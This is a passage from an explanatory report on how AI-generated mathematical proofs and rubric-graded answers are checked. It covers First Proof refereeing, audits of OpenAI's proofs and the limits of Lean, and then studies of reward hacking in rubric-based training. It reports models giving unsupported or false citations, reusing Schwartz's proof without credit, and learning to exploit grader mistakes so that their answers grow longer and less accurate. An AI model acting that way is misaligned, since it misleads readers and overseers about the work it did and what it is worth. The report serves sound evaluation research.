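OpenAI doesn't name the fault either, but cites the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. In the commentary, Paul Nelson, who set the problem, explains what went wrong in an attempt by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, a public model the organisers tested themselves. The unreleased model may have made the same mistake, but neither OpenAI nor Nelson confirms this.

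Problem 2 asks whether one function, W, can keep a certain integral from being zero in every one of a large family of cases. ChatGPT correctly reduced this to finding another function, V, that makes a simpler integral nonzero. It then tried to choose V so that the quantity under the integral is constant wherever it isn't zero, which would settle the matter at once. But no such V exists. In the simplest case the integral is a Gauss sum, whose terms point in different directions in the complex plane. If e(k) is the point on the unit circle at an angle of k × 72°, one small Gauss sum is:

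e(1) − e(2) − e(3) + e(4) = √5 ≈ 2.24

The four terms each have size 1 but partly cancel, so their sum has size less than 4. Showing that such sums never cancel completely requires a proof. ChatGPT skipped that proof and relied on what it called a standard existence result, but the result's condition on V can never hold.

Nelson found the false line by working backwards. He knew from the simplest case that the plan couldn't work, so he looked for the first statement about V that was stronger than what is generally true. Other organisers read the attempts similarly. Shmuel Weinberger knew of an example showing that every proof of the kind the models tried on problem 7 must fail. Mohammed Abouzaid could tell that the proofs of problem 8 had a gap because they didn't show that their separate local adjustments were compatible. He found the false step in one of them only after a careful reading.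 It was the assumption that the edges and corners of a surface have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.

An expert who knows what a solution must contain can use this method to quickly reject a hopeless plan, but it is less useful for catching one bad step in a sound plan.

### Four verdicts, and a floor for correct proofs

The organisers replaced informal discussion with refereeing in the second round. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems between 28 May and 1 June. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and a system from UCLA both called the same OpenAI model many times and checked its work. Princeton's system used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions.

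Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution. They weighed correctness most heavily but had no rubric with separate criteria. An editorial board then used their recommendations to give each solution one of four verdicts, the top two of which count as a pass. The last column below shows the number of solutions in which referees found a missing or wrong citation.

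| Verdict | What it means | Solutions | With a citation fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 | 2 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 | 9 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 | 2 |
| Reject | The approach isn't clearly salvageable | 19 | At least 11 |

So 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

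A proof could pass with a mathematical error in it. Referees who were unsure whether a proof needed minor or major revisions had to decide whether a mathematician in the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus had a similar rule for small slips in competition proofs.

The editors also told referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Missing citations could therefore keep such a proof from getting the top verdict but could not make it fail. Two of the five proofs judged "essentially flawless" had citations missing. In all, 11 of the 17 passing solutions had a citation fault.

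The rule suits a test of whether AI systems can prove theorems, because rejecting a valid proof for its bibliography would understate what they can do. But it also makes a pass weak evidence that the text is fit to publish. UCLA's solution to problem 7 received "minor revisions" even though the referees agreed that it would not meet publication standards. Its arguments were correct, but among other faults, it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it.

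An answer to problem 3 passed despite an omission. The problem asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted random sums holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. However, it did not identify its main tool as a case of a well-known conjecture. A published partial result on that conjecture would have extended the proof to every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. All three referees recommended minor revisions. They had to judge how much was enough, because the problem's authors have no complete answer to use as a reference.

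### Missing credit on problem 2

The rule had its clearest effect on problem 2 of the second round, by Richard Schwartz. In 2025 Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface made of flat triangles whose edges may stretch or shrink, so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. He wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

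Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof to the new setting. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and reused its terms, "T-patterns" and "bends", and even its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. UCLA's system reproduced his argument with the same labels, and cited two much older papers on Möbius bands but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz only as background for the second half of its proof, although it was the first half that followed his. It also credited a smooth construction to the wrong author.

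All three solutions got "minor revisions". Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, made a similar point in Howlett's (2026) *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*: "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism."

Failing to credit Schwartz is unfair to him and misleads readers about what the systems achieved. Someone who saw only the proof might think a model had discovered in a day an idea that took Schwartz years. Adapting his argument was a legitimate way to solve the problem, and one he had expected, but readers needed a proper citation to know that the argument was adapted.

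A referee has to know the source to notice missing credit. Schwartz himself seems to have refereed UCLA's solution, because one reviewer found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the papers cited. On problem 1, referees recognised a technique from Dan Turetsky's work, which neither UCLA's system nor ChatGPT had cited. They thought the systems had probably drawn on it but couldn't be sure. Referees from a neighbouring field might have checked every step of these proofs and found nothing wrong.

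### A false citation that the referees caught

The referees were much stricter when a proof depended on the citation. Problem 5 asks whether a randomly fluctuating quantity has at most one invariant distribution, meaning one that doesn't change over time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that it does. At the crucial step, it cited a result as holding for every starting state, when the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail for a set of starting states that has probability zero.

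A simpler process shows why this matters. Suppose a point moves among the numbers from 0 to 1. If it is at 1/2, it stays there. From any other number, it jumps to a new number chosen uniformly at random. The uniform distribution is invariant, because a starting number drawn from it has zero chance of being exactly 1/2. But the distribution that always places the point at 1/2 is also invariant. A proof of uniqueness must rule out exceptional starting points of this kind, and a result that holds for almost every starting point doesn't.

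ChatGPT had described the everywhere version as the key point of its proof. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors add that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error. ProofCouncil, using the same underlying model, filled the gap with a new argument different from the human solution, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a citation that didn't support the claim. On problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, which doesn't contain it. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. On problem 3, ChatGPT relied on two lemmas that its sources don't contain. Even a slightly weaker version of one lemma would amount to a form of an open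 conjecture. Referees recommended rejecting both solutions.

Unlike missing credit, an unsupported citation at the hardest step leaves the proof incomplete. A specialist knows which step is hardest and will check it first. The unsupported legal citations discussed earlier could be harder to catch, because they might appear in any sentence of an answer.

### Where the referees disagreed

Abouzaid and colleagues publish the individual reports but no overall rate of agreement. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, so their judgments weren't completely independent.

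Two referees disagreed about ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1. One asked for minor revisions because some passages were hard to understand. The other rated it essentially flawless, despite a description of the proof strategy that was "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The description played no part in the proof, so the referee could reasonably discount it, but it would still mislead a student who used it to understand the argument.

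Referees also debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. ProofCouncil cited two papers for a central fact, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but after a long search for a proof they concluded that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution. A similar gap in ChatGPT's solution to problem 10 led to a different verdict, though that solution did not pass either. ChatGPT left its main technical result unproved and cited a paper without explaining how it applied. One referee placed the solution between major revisions and rejection, but all three eventually recommended major revisions.

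These disagreements concern faults that at least one referee noticed. Nobody planted errors in the proofs, so the reports can't show how many faults every referee missed. The same limitation affects tests of automatic graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the second-round reports to build a benchmark for programs that check proofs. GPT-5.5 read each solution with all its reports and listed every error the referees had raised and the exact passage containing it. An error that all the referees missed would not be on the list, so a program that found it would get no credit.

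### Separate scores in the third round

In October 2026, First Proof stopped combining correctness and citations in one verdict. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees gave solutions from five systems separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Scores could be negative, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. But referees found the citations adequate in only seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's, so at least two of ProofCouncil's nine correct proofs and at least three of GPT-6 Astra's seven lacked adequate citations. First Proof says that the models cite the literature much better than before, but the count of solved problems still includes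 proofs with inadequate citations.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a referee score of 0.5 as the threshold for a correct solution. If full marks are 1 and the threshold applies to the average, a proof could count as correct when one referee gave it full marks and another gave it 0. The published scores for each problem would make such a case easy to find and check.

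### An audit, and an objection that was itself wrong

Mathematicians have also re-examined proofs that AI companies had already reviewed and published. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found ten results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) read 18 assessments of these results, at least one for each. For the main results, they found no confirmed error that had withstood further checking.

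One assessment had reported an apparent error, a reversed condition in a lemma about playing many rounds of a quantum game. The lemma sets some of the rounds aside and requires that:

average probability of failure in the remaining rounds > δ

In the original formula, a bar over a symbol means the probability of failure rather than success. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read a condition on the probability of success. For example, if the players fail in 10 per cent of the remaining rounds and δ is 0.2, the original condition is false but the altered one is true. The objection was sound for the altered formula, which may even have a counterexample. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

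This was a false alarm, but an extraction error could also hide a real mistake. If the original formula had been wrong and the extraction had happened to correct it, the reviewer would have approved a formula that wasn't in the paper. Model graders that read extracted text run the same risk.

The auditors' main reservation is about OpenAI's proof of an inequality known as Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer recommended minor revisions. The other found no false statement or counterexample but recommended major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki record the result as "verification incomplete" and argue against averaging the two recommendations, because an average would make the proof look mildly flawed when one reviewer had been unable to finish checking it.

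Reviews varied in depth for the other results too. Three of the ten had only one assessment each, and some reviewers checked the important constants without rederiving every estimate. The failure to find errors is therefore good evidence that some steps are correct, but weak evidence for others.

Later research independently supports some of the conclusions. OpenAI proved that, given a point and a lattice (a regular grid in n dimensions), it is hard to find a lattice point whose distance from the given point is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the minimum. A follow-up by another researcher, Song, extends this result to factors of nearly n^(1/8). Any method that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions. OpenAI's conclusion would then hold even if its proof contained a mistake.

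### Mistakes in eleven preprints

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection of 372 results from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. These 17 cases make up 4.6 per cent of the results. The paper notes that repairs are normal in research at this level.

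A more intensive check of eleven of OpenAI's preprints found many more mistakes. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a program called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one of these preprints, which covered subjects such as the four-dimensional Kakeya problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions held after the proofs were revised. Liu's summary suggests that a model did the internal review, so these errors may have got past a model grader rather than human experts.

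Liu is reporting on OSVerify as a member of the group that developed it. The notes don't define a nontrivial mistake or explain how the group chose the eleven preprints. Even so, finding 17 faults in 372 results but 11 in 11 preprints suggests that the number of known errors depends heavily on how hard someone looks for them.

In OSVerify, one agent breaks a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and another examines each one and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. This copies what a careful referee does. It also uses the fact that language models often can't find an error on their own but can recognise or correct it once someone shows them where it is.

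Liu also describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years, which Liu and two colleagues obtained with the help of AI. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. If each round had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about 7 per cent of the time (0.8¹²). Either the error was very hard for these models to detect or repeated checks tended to overlook the same thing. This is a single case that the tool's developers chose to publish, but it is a reason not to count repeated model reviews as separate opinions.

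OSVerify misses errors too. Its developers tested it on 94 attempts at First Proof problems, 59 invalid and 35 valid. They deliberately used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to simulate problems that a model can't handle reliably. They allowed each method to reject at most 5 per cent of the valid proofs.

| Method | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|
| One model verdict | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 35.9% |
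| OSVerify | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 62.3% |

The zero means that a single verdict could meet the limit on false alarms only by passing every proof. OSVerify did much better but still passed about 25 of the 59 invalid proofs. A stronger model would presumably catch more, but it would also have to check harder proofs by stronger models.

### What a Lean check leaves open

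Readers of a proof in Lean don't have to trust that a referee read each step correctly, because a small program called the kernel checks that every line follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. This check would have caught ChatGPT's mistake on problem 5. The proof would have had to use the cited theorem in its exact form, and the almost-everywhere version would not have supplied what the next line needed. Authors can mark a gap in a Lean proof with the word "sorry", but the files for OpenAI's ten August results list no such gaps in the main proofs.

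Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Nelson's problem from First Proof's first round shows how easily it can change. The problem asks whether a single function W works for every representation π. In some attempts, the model let W depend on π:

- required: there is a W such that, for every π, the integral is nonzero
- proved: for every π, there is a W such that the integral is nonzero

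The stronger version is like asking for one key that opens every door, while the weaker version allows a separate key for each door. Nelson says that the weaker version is much easier and already has a well-known solution. The model had written these attempts in ordinary prose, but Lean would accept a valid proof of the weaker statement.

OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of its 372 October results. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In September, OpenAI had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. That proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and Liu reports that critics questioned whether its formal statement matched the informal one.

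The statement is easier to check when it is short and familiar. Liu reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and released as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. No referee could read all of that, but the hypothesis fits in one sentence: every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. The definitions behind a statement about fluid flow leave more room for a mismatch.

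A paper can also contain a faulty argument for a theorem whose Lean proof is correct. The theorem still holds, but the error matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's method. For the August results, people prepared the manuscripts with help from a model, and the model then formalised the results in Lean, so the manuscripts may still contain such errors.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whose ideas it uses. The kernel would accept a Lean file of Schwartz's argument whether or not it credited him. Liu reports that researchers raised the possibility that key ideas in OpenAI's August results came from their own unpublished work, and that the Navier–Stokes proof also led to a dispute over credit. Reviewers of another August result, on how hard it is to compute a quantity called the permanent, were satisfied with the proof but asked for a clearer account of what was new.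 The general tools were already established, and the new part was the construction that made them work for the permanent.

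## What happened when models were trained on rubric scores

When developers use a rubric to train a model, an error that the rubric misses affects more than one score, because the model learns which kinds of answer earn points, including points for content that isn't there. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When a weak model grader supplied the reward, three stronger graders rejected a growing share of the new credit it gave. A better grader greatly reduced this problem. Even so, when the stronger models compared medical answers without a rubric, they usually preferred the ones from before training.

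### From criteria to a training signal

A rubric reward is a training reward computed directly from the criteria that a model grader marks as met. Mahmoud and colleagues use this formula:

reward = (weight of presence criteria met + weight of absence criteria whose fault the answer avoids) ÷ (total weight of all criteria, ignoring minus signs)

The result lies between 0 and 1. HealthBench subtracts points for a fault, whereas this formula gives points for avoiding it.

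The training method, called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers, the grader scores them all, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An error that no criterion covers doesn't change the reward, so the reward doesn't discourage it.

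A wrongly awarded criterion can do more harm. Suppose a group has four answers that deserve 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, so training reinforces the first and discourages the last. If the grader wrongly credits the last answer with criteria worth 0.4, it also scores 0.8. The mean rises to 0.7, so training now reinforces the worst answer as strongly as the best and discourages the two in between. According to *MetaRubric* (2026), repeated errors of this kind can teach a model to write generic statements instead of the specific information a rubric requires.

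### The case for rubric rewards

Early results were encouraging. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini used them to score the model's responses.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. One of the rubric's seven criteria states the correct dose, about 150 mEq (milliequivalents). In one version of the training, essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (the rubric's absence criteria) 0.9. An answer that recommended twice that dose but met every other criterion would earn 4.3 of the 5.3 points, or 81 per cent. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026),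 a model can learn to exploit weighted sums by meeting easier criteria in place of a critical one.

In the best version of the training, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, the resulting model scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on overall marks given without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7 per cent.

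The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test answers, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes would also have scored well on the test.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics by different authors. They trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

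| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on physicians' rubrics worked about as well as training on rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer. When the model wrote rubrics without seeing the reference answer, training on them was barely better than training on scores from directly comparing each answer with a reference.

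In a related test, removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily foresee another model's mistakes. The test may also have been unable to detect a benefit, because HealthBench's own rubrics mostly reward content and miss many errors, as the planted errors showed.

In mathematics, rubric rewards could improve on the even cruder method of rewarding only correct final answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a model trained this way. Some of its solutions went through several confused steps and then stated the correct result, such as x = 1003, with no justification. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces such solutions, while a rubric that covers the steps could penalise them.

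### Credit that stronger graders rejected

Mahmoud and colleagues, a team at Scale AI that includes Gunjal, studied how much of a rise in reward during training reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with detailed, model-written criteria that did well in the MedHallu test.

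In each field, the researchers trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model from OpenAI. They then had a panel of three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They did not use the panel's marks in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers used 300 test prompts to identify criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They counted this new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

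| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credit, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A grader that agrees with the panel on 83 per cent of criteria still makes errors, and these matter more during training because training rewards the answers that trigger them. By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the panel unanimously said were missing.

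This share can rise even if the answers don't get worse. Once a model has learned most of what it can from a rubric, it makes fewer real improvements, so a larger proportion of its new marks come from criteria the grader happens to mark differently this time. The scores are better evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel's average reward for medical answers rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising.

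HealthBench results, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria, followed the same pattern:

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the model trained with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its gain but still finished well above its starting point. On this measure, training with the weak grader was better than no training, but stopping earlier would have been better.

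The problem also occurred in larger models. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that was wrong again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The panel is also fallible. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts' marks on about 3,200 criteria. Macro F1 was 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel's members, 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as closely as the panel's members did, some of its agreement with the panel may come from habits that these models share. The experts also marked only answers by older GPT-4 models, and answers by a model trained to score well could fool a panel and a physician in different ways.

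A more controlled experiment supports the conclusion that a grader's flaws can cause the damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench rubrics with and without a deliberate flaw in the reward, a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature. The model scored 42.8 per cent on HealthBench before training, 47.4 per cent after training without the bonus, and 36.1 per cent after training with a bonus for praising its own answer.

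Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, which covered two datasets and four kinds of bonus. The researchers think that in the other two, the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to come across it in time. They also found that the model picked up a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. If that holds for real graders, the most harmful biases may be towards features that good answers usually have, such as thoroughness.

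### Three ways of accepting too little

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training graders gave wrong credit in each of 53,447 cases. A smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

The table illustrates them with criteria from a RubricHub rubric reproduced in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The rubric is for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow. The answers are invented.

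| Mistake | Share of cases | What the criterion requires | Answer that doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Much less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7 | "It becomes much less common after age 5." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Unlikely in older children because the bone changes shape and the ligament strengthens | "Older children have more mature joints." |
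| Accepting a related idea | 29.4% | Peak incidence between 2 and 3 years | "It mostly affects preschool children." |

The graders gave credit for compound criteria when only some parts were satisfied. Their instructions told them to mark a criterion as met only if every part was satisfied, except in lists introduced by phrases such as "for example", where one item was enough.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions with both graders. Those proportions also changed little during training, so the trained model apparently learned to trigger the same types of mistake more often rather than find new ones. However, models classified all the mistakes, and the descriptions had to leave out the medical content, so the figures don't show whether the missing half of a criterion was something important,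 such as a dose, or a minor detail.

Physicians sometimes make similar allowances, as in the ClinConsensus study. In training, such leniency teaches the model that general advice is enough.

Splitting compound criteria, as Dixit and Hosseini did for HealthBench Professional, should prevent the first mistake. The other two are harder to prevent by rewording, because the criterion about peak incidence is already short and exact.

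Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without the panel, when the model stops improving. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns what rubrics require. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

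The same experiment showed how much of the reward depends on knowing what the rubric requires. Before any training, the model received an average medical reward of 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric. Without seeing it, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini never exceeded 0.38. The gap exists partly because the criteria state facts that the model can copy, and partly because some requirements are nearly impossible to guess. For example, the rubric for nursemaid's elbow gives credit for the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and for a section titled "Upper Age Limit".

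### When the rubric itself rewards worse answers

Better grading can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. To test whether the rubrics did this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it.

The judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The same judges graded the same answers both times, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

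The judges without a rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench, whose questions and rubrics the model had not seen in training:

| Quality | RubricHub, untrained | RubricHub, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
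| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

For factual correctness, a score of 5 meant one or two wrong claims, and a 3 meant three or four. The drop from 4.85 to 4.00 therefore suggests about one more wrong claim per answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' balance of presence and absence criteria explains much of this. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria held 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to any answer.

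This balance favours long answers. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, of which 27 require something to be present and 3 require something to be absent. The model adds a paragraph that meets two more presence criteria but contains a false statement. If the grader notices, the answer loses the criterion "contains no medically incorrect statements" but still has a net gain of one criterion. A second false statement doesn't lower the score further, because the answer has already lost that criterion.

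The question about nursemaid's elbow is a real example of the same pressure. One sentence could answer it, but its rubric has 16 criteria. Two reward a brief, focused answer, while others reward anatomical explanations, a numbered list and a separate section.

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20). But the number of presence criteria met was not linked to the proportion of claims that were wrong (−0.01). This suggests that the extra errors come mainly from answers making more claims, rather than from each claim becoming less reliable.

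These correlations don't prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline. A direct test would be to train the same model with more weight on absence criteria and see whether accuracy recovers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this test but didn't run it. Gunjal and colleagues found that pitfall criteria made no difference, which is a reason to doubt that adding model-written ones would be enough.

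### How far the reversal can be trusted

The judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions that favoured short answers. They had to score conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Human experts might judge differently, since the attorneys and law professors who compared answers without a rubric tended to prefer longer ones. Physicians might share that tendency, so the 78.4 per cent figure may not predict which answers they would choose. Blind comparisons in which physicians also marked every false claim would show which answers they prefer and whether accuracy fell.

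The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, judges preferred the trained model on 68 per cent of prompts when they had the physicians' rubrics, and the untrained model on 57 per cent when they didn't. Presence criteria carry 76.1 per cent of the weight in HealthBench, which fits the explanation based on balance. But the questions were also different and the answers grew less in length, which could also explain the weaker reversal.

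Models wrote all the training rubrics, and physicians might have written better ones. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that model-written rubrics can give higher scores to answers designed to exploit them than to honest ones. In its tasks, the honest answer admits that the evidence is missing or contradictory, while the exploiting answer gives a confident conclusion.

Evidence on expert-written rubrics is more favourable but thin. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria that GPT-5-mini used to grade the answers. It informally compared a sample of answers from before and after training and found no systematic loss of quality. However, the paper tested instruction following, not medical accuracy, and an informal comparison could easily miss one more false claim per answer.

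Mahmoud and colleagues' main model is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they trained it only once in each setting. They trained larger versions only with the weak grader, so nobody has shown that a much stronger model would produce worse answers under a well-applied rubric. A model with more medical knowledge could add true facts where this one added false ones, although its answers might still become too long.

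### Hiding part of the rubric

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares exploiting a rubric to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of one fixed target. The simplest proposed repair, from Yang, Guo and colleagues (also mostly at Scale AI), adapts dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. It ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

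When only some of the rubric's criteria count toward a score, a habit such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary earns points only if the criterion for good organisation happens to be among them. An answer that is better in many ways scores well whichever criteria are used.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark answers to other questions. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, with rubrics by physicians, and the science test was a benchmark called ResearchQA. These are the stronger grader's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

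| Test | Peak without dropout | Late average without dropout | Late average with about half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The late averages cover steps 400 to 600. Dropout reduced the decline by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better result than either late average. Finding the peak requires a stronger grader, which costs about 20 times as much for the same amount of text, but the developer only has to use it occasionally.

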